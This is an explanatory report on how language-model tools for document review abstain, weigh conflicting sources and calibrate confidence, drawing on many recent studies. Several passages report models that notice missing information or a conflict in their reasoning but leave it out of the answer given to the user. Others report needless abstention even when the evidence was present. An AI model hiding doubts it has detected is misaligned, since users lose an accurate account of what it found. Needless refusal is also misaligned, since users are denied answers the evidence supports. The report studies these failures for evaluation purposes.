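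Most of the 20 models did poorly on most of the sets. Among Meta's Llama models, increasing the size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) made almost no difference to how often they abstained when they should. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the versions without it, even on maths and science. Letting them reason at greater length improved their accuracy on ordinary reasoning tasks but generally made them abstain even less. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt that the final answer left out.

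A small language model classified responses as abstentions or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The definition of abstention was generous, since an answer with a suitable caveat also counted. Neither of these measurement issues is likely to explain why larger models did no better. A more serious limitation is that the newest models tested date from early 2025.

Current models can do far better when the task explicitly lets them abstain. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave twelve recent models satellite records from 56 places, along with tools for analysing them, and asked how the land had changed. Every answer field accepted "insufficient evidence". Twelve of the 238 questions covered periods with too few clear images to support a conclusion, and each model attempted them three times, making 36 runs per model. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in all 36,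 Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, Kimi K2.5 in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5, so buyers can't assume that a model has this ability. Twelve questions are a small sample, and a period with hardly any usable images is easier to notice than one missing page in forty.

Tools that use retrieval may retrieve passages that are not enough to infer the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the passages were sufficient. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results: small models abstained or made mistakes even when the passages were sufficient, while large models answered even when the passages were insufficient. A company that upgrades to a larger model may therefore get fewer needless abstentions but more unsupported answers.

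### Detecting a gap and answering anyway

A model may give an unsupported answer because it didn't detect that information was missing, or because it detected the gap but answered anyway. These two failures need different fixes. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured them separately in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They had a language model check whether the written reasoning mentioned missing information, and then whether the final answer abstained.

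Two open models were trained on problems with missing premises, with good responses rewarded in the usual way. The abstention rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking rose from 21.1% to 63.6%. After training, its reasoning mentioned the gap in 77.8% of cases, so it answered at least 14% of the problems despite having noted that something was missing. The other model, a version of DeepSeek R1, mentioned the gap in 64.7% of cases after training and abstained in 52.7%.

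The remedy is to make the model write "answerable" or "unanswerable" before it tries to solve the problem, and stop there if it writes "unanswerable". After training with this format, the model abstained nearly every time it detected a gap. That measure excludes gaps the model fails to detect, and failing to detect a gap would be the more common failure in a contract with a missing page.

The rewards in this training also contain a preference about when to abstain. A correct abstention or a correct answer earns 1 point, a needless abstention costs 1, and a wrong or unsupported answer earns 0. If u is the chance that a question is unanswerable, abstaining earns u − (1 − u) on average. A model that would certainly solve the problem if it had a solution earns 1 − u by answering. Abstaining pays only when

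u − (1 − u) > 1 − u

which means that u must be above 2/3. A hospital or a law firm would probably want a tool to stop well before that point.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found the same mismatch in maths problems that they or others had made unsolvable. Five open models, prompted to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, did so for between 17% and 54% of the problems. In the other responses, the models either invented the missing information, such as a handling charge of $9.99, or repeated the same reasoning until they reached their limit of 10,000 tokens.

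Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts and requested an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model replied "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason, but this is limited evidence because the question reveals that the problem is unanswerable and the model only has to find the flaw. The models' activations provide better evidence. By the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier trained on them usually distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy. When the researchers used such a signal to interrupt the model and encourage it to abstain, the weakest model's abstention rate rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only about one percentage point.

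Even if the activations contain this information, the confidence score may not reflect it well. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested this on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. He sorted questions into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and those that had no answer. He then trained simple classifiers on measures of token probability. They separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.84, but were worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.67. In the smallest model, confidence was about the same for unanswerable questions as for wrong answers.

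Classifiers trained on the activations reached 0.97 to 0.99 on the same task, but Wagner shows that much of this came from the wording of the questions. A classifier given only the words of each question, with no language model, reached 0.87. He therefore repeated the test on real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. There the activations gave AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73, and token probabilities gave 0.50 to 0.58. The activations still did better, but neither source was good enough to rely on alone.

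Wagner proposes two thresholds, one for whether the question has an answer and one for whether the answer is right. In the 8-billion-parameter model, with fixed limits on both kinds of error, this kept 75% of the correct answers, while a single threshold on confidence kept 31%. Answerability differs from Keynes's weight, since a question can remain unanswerable after an exhaustive search. But the experiment supports the same practical conclusion, that one number can't represent both how likely an answer is to be right and whether there was a proper basis for giving one.

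### When "insufficient evidence" is the wrong verdict

Review tools should not necessarily abstain more often, because abstaining has drawbacks and some abstentions have nothing to do with missing evidence. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions sharply increased abstention in every model tested. The models answered most of those questions correctly once the option was removed. This is weak evidence that they knew the answers, since guessing gets half of such questions right, but it shows that the format of a form can change how many gaps a tool reports. The paper suggests extended reasoning as a remedy. This is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning reduced abstention, although in their study the models should have abstained.

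Pavlíček and colleagues traced where needless abstentions arose in a fact-checking system. They checked 293 claims with a 9-billion-parameter model, first using small collections of evidence in which the relevant passages were easy to find. The system labelled 34 claims "not enough information" when the correct label was "supported" or "refuted". The model had received all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. It answered "not enough information" itself for 15 of these, and for the other 18 the software replaced the model's definite verdict with that label.

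The replacements came from safety rules. One of them accepts "supported" or "refuted" only if the model has also marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. For a claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions, the model's reasoning correctly ended in "refuted", but its verdict field contained "supported". Since no passage was marked as supporting the claim, the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". A user would have taken this as a reason to search for more evidence, although the decisive sentence was already there. Searching can still help in other cases. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points with the full collections, which included some twenty million Wikipedia passages.

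Irrelevant passages can have a similar effect. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen-2.5-7B on short factual questions, including many that it could answer from memory. Without passages, the model refused none of the questions it should have been able to answer. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 35.5% of them. Replacing one of the ten with a relevant passage brought the refusal rate back to zero.

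Training the model to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge mostly made it refuse more often, whether or not it should have. With ten irrelevant passages, needless refusals rose from 35.5% to 67.8%, and the share of proper refusals rose from 25.7% to 65.1%.

Whether such a refusal is a fault depends on the task. If a journalist asks for a country's capital, a model that learned it in training should answer even when all ten passages are irrelevant. But a model can't have learned the notice period of a private supply contract in training, so if a contract reviewer asks for it and all ten passages are irrelevant, "insufficient evidence" is the only acceptable verdict. A company should therefore be wary of choosing a review tool for its low refusal rate on general-knowledge tests.

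Abstention is harder to excuse on the satellite questions, where the evidence was available. On 41 questions that required mapping a change from the images, GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models returned "insufficient evidence" in 46% to 67% of their runs. Zhang and colleagues found that in these runs the models typically used their tools only two or three times and mostly never looked at an image. When the same three models answered such questions, they were right in 85% to 98% of the runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on nearly half the questions that Astra always declined.

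A model can thus return "insufficient evidence" after searching everything or when it has barely started, as with the two lawyers at 50%. A user can tell these cases apart only if the tool also reports what it opened, read and left out.

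## Conflicting evidence

Suppose the tool now finds both the clause in the supply contract that lets the customer leave on 60 days' notice and the amendment on page 38 that removes this right. It no longer lacks information, but the two passages support opposite verdicts. This conflict is easy to settle because an amendment overrides the text it amends, so "No" should score close to 1. If page 38 held only an unsigned draft of the amendment, the file wouldn't show whether the right still exists, and the score should be much lower. The score should therefore depend on how well the tool can settle a conflict, as well as on whether there is one.

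### Contradictions that disappear on closer reading

Sources often seem to conflict because they are about different things. A price list from 2023 and one from 2025 can give different prices and both be right. A contract may define "termination" to exclude the expiry of a fixed term, while an email about the contract uses the word to include it. One trial may find that a drug works in adults and another that it doesn't work in children. A score of 0.5 for each answer would be misleading in these cases, because the uncertainty is about what the user is asking. A better tool would give an answer for each date, definition or group, or ask which one the user means.

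*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,293 examples to test whether software can detect conflicts. One example asks for the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, and its sources give figures from different years. Others contain false statements that researchers had planted, or concern matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. A source is certain to be wrong only in the examples with planted statements. People also find these distinctions hard. When the team examined 50 cases in which their software disagreed with the reference labels, they attributed 28 of the disagreements to the labels, some of which were out of date.

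Web sources often contradict each other. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports explicit contradictions in the passages for 57.2% of 1,814 questions. The researchers built the collection to study contradictions, so the share may well be lower in ordinary searches.

A source can also conflict with what the model learned in training. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a common cause, such as when a company has moved since the model was trained and its new letterhead shows the new address. A user can hardly detect this kind of conflict, because the only document they have is consistent with itself. When two passages disagree, a tool can quote both, but it can't cite a page for something the model learned in training.

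### How far a disagreement should lower the score

Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and both answers are equally likely before anyone looks at a source. A source's reliability is the chance that it gives the right answer, whichever answer that is. The company's contract database has a reliability of 0.9 and the sales team's summaries have a reliability of 0.7. For one contract, the database entry is "yes" and the summary is "no". If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

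odds of "yes" = 1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 27/7

which is a probability of 27/34, or 0.79. Counting contracts gives the same result. Of 10,000 contracts, 5,000 have "yes" as the right answer, and the database is right and the summary wrong for 5,000 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 1,350 of them. Among the other 5,000, the database is wrong and the summary right for 5,000 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 350. The company would see the same disagreement in all 1,700 cases, and "yes" is right in 1,350.

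The database alone would justify a score of 0.90. If the summary agreed with it, the score should rise to 0.95, which is above the company's threshold of 0.92, so a contract would go through without a check. Because the two disagree, the verdict stays at "yes" but its score should fall by 11 points.

If "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, two equally reliable sources that disagree cancel out and the score returns to 0.5, whether their reliability is 0.6 or 0.99. The score is also 0.5 with no sources, although the weight of evidence is very different. If only 20% of the company's contracts let the customer leave early, the starting odds are 1/4 instead of 1, and the same disagreement leaves "yes" at 0.2.

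Companies can check whether their sources are as reliable as assumed by measuring how often they disagree. Two independent sources that are each right 99% of the time should disagree in about 2% of cases. If the company finds disagreement in 10%, at least one source is less reliable than the company thought, or the sources are about different things.

### Three copies against one

Suppose three sources support "yes" and one supports "no", all with a reliability of 0.8. Each "yes" source multiplies the odds of "yes" by 4, and the "no" source divides them by 4. If the sources are independent, the odds of "yes" are 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 16, and the probability is 0.94. If the three "yes" sources are copies of one document, they count only once, so the odds are 4 ÷ 4 = 1 and the probability is 0.50.

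A company often can't be sure whether its sources are copies, and even a small chance of copying matters. Three independent sources all support the right answer 51.2% of the time and all support the wrong one 0.8% of the time. For copies, these figures are 80% and 20%. If there is a 10% chance that the three are copies, their agreement multiplies the odds by

(0.9 × 0.512 + 0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 19.9

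instead of 64. Dividing by 4 for the opposing source gives odds of about 5, or a probability of 0.83. With a 50% chance of copying, the probability is 0.61. The drop is steep because three independent sources are so rarely all wrong that copying becomes the likeliest explanation when they are.

Language models seem to treat copies of a report as extra evidence. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged whether news reports about invented people were true. Repeating the same report moved their answers from "Unsure" to "True". One model, Gemini Flash, usually answered "True" after a single unverified report. The models had no other information about the invented people, so they accepted lies and truths at nearly the same rates.

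Telling a model where its documents come from can also weaken the effect of evidence that should count. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports that an instruction can reduce the effect of evidence that is not a copy. It also cites an earlier finding that statements about the source reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log odds. Near even odds, 0.12 is about three percentage points.

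Double counting can also happen when a tool uses several models to check one another. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that messages from three agents that share a model family, a document collection or an earlier result may contain much less independent information than they appear to.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Some software combines the outputs of several sources with a fixed formula, and an unsuitable formula can turn a conflict into certainty. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, two doctors agree that a patient has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. Combining their scores with a formula called Dempster's rule gives a tumour a score of 1, although both doctors considered it unlikely.

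Dempster's rule, a standard way of combining evidence, multiplies the doctors' numbers for every pair of diagnoses. It then discards the pairs that contradict each other and rescales what is left so that it adds up to 1. As *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) works out, the contradictory pairs account for 0.9999 of the total. Only the pair in which both doctors diagnose a tumour survives, with 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Rescaling gives

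0.0001 ÷ (1 − 0.9999) = 1

The patient therefore has a tumour with complete certainty, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

One reply is that the rule assumes fully reliable sources, as *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) explains. One doctor has ruled out concussion and the other has ruled out meningitis, so if both are infallible, only the tumour remains. But two doctors who contradict each other almost completely can't both be infallible.

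The two zeros do all the work. If each doctor moves just 0.001 from the favoured diagnosis to the one the other doctor favours, the same calculation gives

tumour = 0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 2 × 0.989 × 0.001) = 0.048

and meningitis and concussion get about 0.476 each. A change of one in a thousand in the inputs has lowered the result from 100% to 5%. Any tool that multiplies the probabilities from two models and rescales them has this weakness, whether or not its makers have heard of Dempster.

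Another reply is to discount each source before combining them. If the analyst trusts each doctor only 90%, a tenth of each doctor's support goes to "any of the three". Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01, and leaves 0.05 undecided. R Project's *Zadeh Example* reworks the case differently, based on a reply by the researcher Rolf Haenni, and the tumour is again by far the least plausible diagnosis. *DSmT*, a paper that proposes a rival rule, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. That is true, since Dempster's rule still favours the tumour with the original numbers. But the makers of a review tool choose their own inputs, and they can rarely justify a probability of exactly zero.

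The discarded 0.9999 is useful because it measures how much the sources contradict each other. One version of the rule skips the rescaling and keeps this number. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* reports that many researchers argue against using the combined result without first checking the level of conflict. A tool could follow this advice by sending every high-conflict case to a person.

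### Early evidence that confidence ignores conflict

Language models don't apply an explicit rule for combining evidence, so only experiments can show how their scores respond to conflicts. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tested a model that answered each question using 100 Wikipedia passages. In some of the passages that contained the right answer, they replaced it with a wrong one of the same type, for example changing the year a football team last won its division from 1995 to 1936.

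On a set of real search queries, the model's confidence in the original answer fell in 48% of cases when a quarter of these passages were changed and in 52% when all of them were. These rates are close to chance, so the score could not be used to detect a conflict on these queries. On a set of quiz questions, confidence fell more often, in 62% to 74% of cases.

When half of the passages supported each answer, the model still gave the original answer more often, by 52% to 25% on the search queries and by 59% to 15% on the quiz questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that it used what it had learned in training to break ties. It also relied on very few passages. When the researchers changed all but the three most influential passages, the model still gave the original answer nearly 70% of the time.

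They then trained a separate program to abstain when the passages conflicted. It scored 98.6% on the kind of conflict used in its training, a swapped name or date, but only 13.6% on questions with two valid readings and 28.6% on questions whose answer had changed over time. A buyer should therefore ask which kinds of conflict a vendor used to test a conflict detector.

### The same two documents in a different order

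A more recent experiment measured calibration directly. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. They gave the questions to six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The score was the token probability of the chosen answer, with only YES and NO allowed. The averages over the six models were:

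| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Correct one only | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.813 |
| Incorrect one only | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.477 |
| Both, correct one first | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.754 |
| Both, incorrect one first | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.654 |

The last two rows differ only in the order of the documents. Reversing the order doubled the average calibration error and changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. All six models did better with the correct document first, but the advantage ranged from 19.3 percentage points for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

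A model can give a high confidence score to an answer that depends on the order of its sources. For example, when asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B gave YES a probability that rounds to 1.000 with the correct page first and 0.000 with the incorrect page first. Either order would have produced a verdict with a score of 1.00, although by the earlier calculation, two equally reliable sources that disagree should produce a score of 0.5. Retrieval software commonly puts the best-matching passage first, so in a real tool the verdict could depend on which page shares more words with the question.

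### False evidence with nothing to contradict it

The worst results came from prompts with only the incorrect page, where no documents conflicted. The models were right less than half the time, and their average ECE was eight times as high as with only the correct page. Replacing the correct page with the incorrect one lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points but average confidence by only about 5. The AUROC fell slightly below 0.5, so a confidence threshold was useless. Keeping only the most confident quarter of the answers lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

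In contract review, a tool that looks for disagreement between its sources would find nothing wrong with a file that holds only a superseded version of the agreement. If that version is complete and legible, the tool has no gap to report and no second passage to compare.

Even a few such cases can produce many of the errors. Suppose 950 of 1,000 questions come with only a correct document and 50 with only an incorrect one. At the accuracies above, about 80 errors would come from the 950 and about 29 from the 50. The 50 questions would then account for more than a quarter of the errors, yet their confidence scores would look much like those of the other questions.

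The experiment is a somewhat unfair test because the prompt told the models to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", so a model that followed the incorrect page was following its instructions. Its high confidence may have been a reasonable measure of how well the page supported its answer. The ECE compares that confidence with the medical truth, which is what a patient cares about. The models were also small, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where it was on by default.

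Repeating the question doesn't solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had a language model rewrite supporting passages to include plausible errors, then drew 15 answers to each question from three open models. With the rewritten passages, most or all of the 15 answers were often wrong. For many questions that a model had mostly answered correctly without any passage, most answers became wrong, while a logit-based measure of uncertainty stayed low.

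### A score that takes conflict into account

Han and colleagues tried to repair the score by adding a second number. They trained a simple classifier, called a detector, to estimate the chance r that an answer is wrong despite a confidence above 0.7. The detector used the model's confidence and related measures, together with numerical representations of the question and the documents. If c is the model's confidence, the new score is

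s = 0.5 × c − 0.5 × r

An answer with c = 0.95 and r = 0.60 scores 0.175, so it ranks below one with c = 0.80 and r = 0.10, which scores 0.35. The score is for ranking answers. It can be negative, so it is not the probability that an answer is correct.

The new ranking made the models much more accurate when they answered only the quarter of the questions with the highest scores. Accuracy was 33.4 percentage points higher than with confidence alone if the prompt contained only the incorrect document, and 14.4 points higher if it contained both documents with the incorrect one first. Llama 3.1 8B still made many errors when given only the incorrect document. It was right on 64% of the questions it answered, up from 30%.

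The main limitation is that a separate detector was trained for each arrangement of documents. One was trained only on prompts whose sole document was incorrect, so it may have learned that answers which agree with the document are wrong. That rule would be harmful wherever the document is right. To use the detector only on false documents, a company would need to know which ones were false, and it could then remove them instead.

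Another version, which relied on a comparison across conditions, did no better than raw confidence. Its AUROC was 0.460 with only the incorrect document, compared with 0.478 for raw confidence. With both documents and the incorrect one first, its AUROC was 0.581, compared with 0.655. This version was at a disadvantage because it learned to predict large drops in confidence relative to the correct-only prompt, instead of actual errors. A general detector trained on actual errors might do better, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work.

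### When contradictory passages leave confidence unchanged

Stated confidence has a similar weakness. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models with 8 billion parameters, which answered factual questions and stated their confidence. The models received either one passage with the right answer or the same passage with two others. When the two others supported a wrong answer, the models still committed to one answer and their average confidence stayed about the same, while the ECE rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other.

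Oddly, passages unrelated to the question raised average confidence. The models seem to have treated more text as more evidence. A company that sets its tool to retrieve more passages per question may therefore see higher scores without any improvement in the verdicts.

However, high confidence is sometimes justified even when the text is contradictory. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) gave GPT-4o science questions with a correct explanation, then added sentences that negated about half of it. The model's stated confidence fell only from 0.986 to 0.977, and its accuracy only from 91.5% to 90.5%. It evidently ignored the negated sentences, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall. There was twice as much correct text as negated text, whereas *NOVA* used two false passages for each correct one.

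### Should a model fall back on what it learned?

Liu and colleagues trained models to ignore irrelevant passages and to rely on their own knowledge when no passage is helpful. The models were also trained to rely on their own knowledge when passages contradict each other, because they can't reliably determine which passage is right. After training on about 2,000 examples, the average ECE of four models was between 0.26 and 0.34, down from between 0.37 and 0.44. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most of the test passages were synthetic.

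Having a model fall back on its own knowledge when passages contradict each other makes sense for quiz questions, but it would be a bad rule for contract review. If the termination clause and the amendment disagree, the model can only guess from what supply contracts usually contain. The information that settles the matter is in the passages, including which one is later and whether anyone signed it.

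Even for public facts, the rule can discard good evidence. Take the earlier sources with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and suppose that the model's own knowledge is right 60% of the time. A model that ignores both sources is right 60% of the time. Combining all three is better even when the model's knowledge supports the weaker source:

odds = 27/7 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 18/7

When sources conflict, the answer from the stronger source has a probability of 0.72, or 0.85 if the model's own knowledge agrees with it. Falling back on the model's knowledge is reasonable only when the sources roughly cancel out or their reliability is unknown. It is especially risky for facts that have changed since training, because the model's knowledge then agrees with the outdated passage instead of the newer, correct one.

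Liu and colleagues present the rule mainly as a way to prevent overconfidence, and accept that it may lower confidence without correcting the answer. A tool could keep only that part of the rule, lowering the score when the evidence conflicts but still taking the verdict from the best source.

### Conflict in newer models

Tests of models from 2026 have looked more at whether the models report a conflict than at their confidence scores. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They chose 86 questions on health, economics and psychology that all five models could answer reliably from memory, then gave the models documents that argued for a wrong answer.

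In multiple-choice tests with these and similar documents, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. The models usually adopted the document's answer on every question set except one, where the false claims were blatant. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 stuck to the right answer most often. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their written reasoning but left it out of the explanation for the user.

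The models gave fewer warnings about more plausible documents. In a second test with realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible, which are the ones readers most need to be warned about. The researchers didn't ask the models for a confidence level, so the results don't show whether a score would have fallen when a model gave no warning.

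These tests also favour models that rely on their training over the document, because Luo and colleagues kept only questions where the models' answers from training were right and the document was wrong. In a company's files, a document that conflicts with a model's training is often an unusual contract rather than an error. A buyer would need a test that also includes cases where the document is right and the answer from training is wrong.

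Telling a model to be balanced may not help much. In *ConflictScore*, Liu and colleagues gave two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 web pages that disagreed on 100 contentious questions. They counted the claims in each answer that some pages supported and others contradicted. An answer that acknowledged both sides could count as supported by all the pages. For GPT-5.4 Mini, 51.3% of the claims were in conflict under an ordinary prompt and 50.2% under the prompt that most strongly encouraged balance.

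*AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge how urgently a patient needs care, reports a more encouraging result. When GPT-5.4 was given invented ratings that disagreed, on cases where all the physicians had agreed, its verdicts still depended mainly on the details of the case. A reviewer would similarly want a contract tool to base its verdict on a clear clause mainly on the clause itself, even if someone attached a baseless objection.

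### Claims about who wrote a document

The calculations above assumed that the reliability of each source was known, but a model has to infer it from the text, for example from a letterhead, a date or a formal style. Kim and colleagues gave their models evidence that always supported the right answer but varied in its apparent source. The models stated higher confidence when the text cited a reputable source or recent research than when it cited an anonymous post or older findings. This response is sensible, but accuracy did not always improve with confidence.

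*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed origin changed how much weight models gave to a piece of evidence, even when nothing in the text confirmed the claim. Anyone can write "official guidance" at the top of a page, but information that the tool's maker supplies from outside the document is harder to fake. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu et al., 2025) found that models had trouble when news sources of differing credibility disagreed, and that background information on the sources improved their fact-checking. For the supply contract, the equivalent would be a record from the company's system showing who signed each document and when.

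### Medical studies that disagree

Systematic reviews test whether a model can weigh studies instead of counting them. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Each model received the studies behind each conclusion and had to judge whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time.

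The models did worst when the reviewers had concluded that the effect was uncertain, and they tended to pick a more definite answer. Asking them to grade the quality of each study first did not remove the problem. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but this tendency resembles the tendency to answer rather than abstain when evidence is missing.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when every study, taken alone, supported the reviewers' conclusion, and 41.2% when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to decide what each study supported. A model that can reach the right answer from each study separately will probably also reach it from all of them together.

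Reviewers who pool results can correctly conclude that a treatment works even when no single study found a significant effect. Suppose three trials of equal size each find that a treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 6. Each result is 1.67 standard errors from zero, short of the usual cut-off of 1.96, so each report concludes that there was no significant difference. Pooling the trials reduces the standard error to 6 ÷ √3, or about 3.5. The combined result is 2.9 standard errors from zero, which is good evidence that the treatment works. A model that counts the reports' conclusions would instead return "no difference" with high confidence, because all three reports agree.

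Pooling is valid only if the three reports come from three trials. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that researchers often publish several articles about one trial, so Cochrane treats the study as the unit of evidence. The paper finds that language models give too much weight to several publications from the same trial, even when they identify the shared origin. If the three reports above described the same patients, the standard error would still be 6, and the evidence for the treatment would be no stronger than after the first report.

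## What happens when a confident verdict is false

Suppose the company cancels the supply contract because of a "yes" scored 0.95, and the supplier's lawyer replies with a copy of the amendment on page 38. This one error is weak evidence that the tool's scores are worthless, because even a calibrated tool gets one in twenty verdicts scored 0.95 wrong. Among 20 such verdicts, a calibrated tool has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of making at least one error but only about a 0.3% chance of making five or more, so five or more errors would be good evidence of overconfidence.

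Bayes' rule gives the weight of each error. Suppose the tool's verdicts at 0.95 are either 95% correct, as the score implies, or only 75% correct. A miss is five times as likely from the worse tool (0.25 ÷ 0.05), so it multiplies the odds of the worse tool by 5. A correct verdict multiplies them by 0.75 ÷ 0.95, or 0.79. If the company starts with a 5% suspicion that it has the worse tool, these are the results:

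| What the company has seen | Chance that it has the worse tool |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One miss and nothing else | 21% |
| One miss and 19 correct verdicts | 0.3% |
| Five misses and 15 correct verdicts | 83% |

A confident verdict that turns out to be false raises suspicion of the tool when considered alone, but considering it together with 19 correct verdicts leaves suspicion lower than it was before. People who hear about an error rarely hear about the correct verdicts.

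A score of exactly 1.00 is an exception. As a probability it leaves no room for error, so a single wrong verdict disproves it.

### The price of a confident error

Some statistical measures penalize a wrong verdict more heavily the higher its score. These include squared error, which the Brier score averages, and logarithmic loss, which is used in pretraining. Logarithmic loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the tool gave to the true outcome. For a wrong verdict, p is 1 minus the score.

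| Score of the wrong verdict | Squared error | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | Infinite |

Squared error can't exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes a mistake at 0.99 from one at 0.999, while logarithmic loss has no upper limit. The choice of measure affects how sure a tool should be before it reports an extreme score. If a tool could report only 0.60 or 0.99, then 0.99 would give the better average squared error whenever the chance of being right was above about 80%. Under logarithmic loss, the threshold would be 88%.

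The company's own loss from a wrong verdict depends on whether the score falls below 0.92, the threshold for review by a lawyer. A wrong verdict at 0.60 gets checked, and the lawyer catches it for $4. A wrong verdict at 0.93 or 0.999 goes unchecked and costs $50, which is 12.5 times as much.

### Errors above the threshold

Suppose 8,000 of the tool's 10,000 verdicts clear the threshold. If those 8,000 are 95% correct, the company accepts 400 errors. If they are 88% correct, it accepts 960. Checking all 8,000 would cost $32,000, while the unchecked errors cost $20,000 in the first case and $48,000 in the second. Skipping the checks therefore saves money in the first case but not in the second.

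The lawyers who review the remaining 2,000 low-scoring verdicts can't tell the company which case it is in. They might find 600 errors, and they would find the same 600 whether the company had accepted 400 or 960 other wrong verdicts. A monthly report that 30% of the low-scoring verdicts were wrong could reassure managers, since it seems to show that mistakes get low scores. The company would have to check some of the accepted verdicts to tell the two cases apart.

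A company that waits for complaints will discover an unrepresentative sample of the hidden errors, mostly those that led it to act. If the tool wrongly reports that a contract allows early termination, the other party will object when the company tries to leave. But if the tool wrongly reports that the contract doesn't allow it, the company keeps paying, and nobody has a reason to check the contract again.

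### When many errors have one cause

The expected number of errors is the same whether they occur separately or together, but the total varies much more when they occur together. If each of the 8,000 accepted verdicts independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the total will usually be between 360 and 440. Suppose instead that the contracts come from 80 templates, with 100 contracts each, and that the tool independently has a 5% chance of misreading each template and getting every contract on it wrong. The average is still 400 errors, but there is about a 5% chance of 800 or more and about a 2% chance of none.

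Errors that share a cause are also weaker evidence that a tool is overconfident. Five errors in 20 verdicts are strong evidence if they are independent, but closer to one observation if all five contracts use the same template. A clean record can mislead for the same reason, since 100 correct verdicts on one template give little information about the other 79 templates. One advantage of shared causes is that a lawyer who finds the cause of one error can search for the rest.

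### Advice with the wrong label

A false verdict with a high score does harm when people accept it. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggested answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The suggestions came from a script that was right for 10 of the 20 puzzles, while participants in a pilot had solved about 26% on their own.

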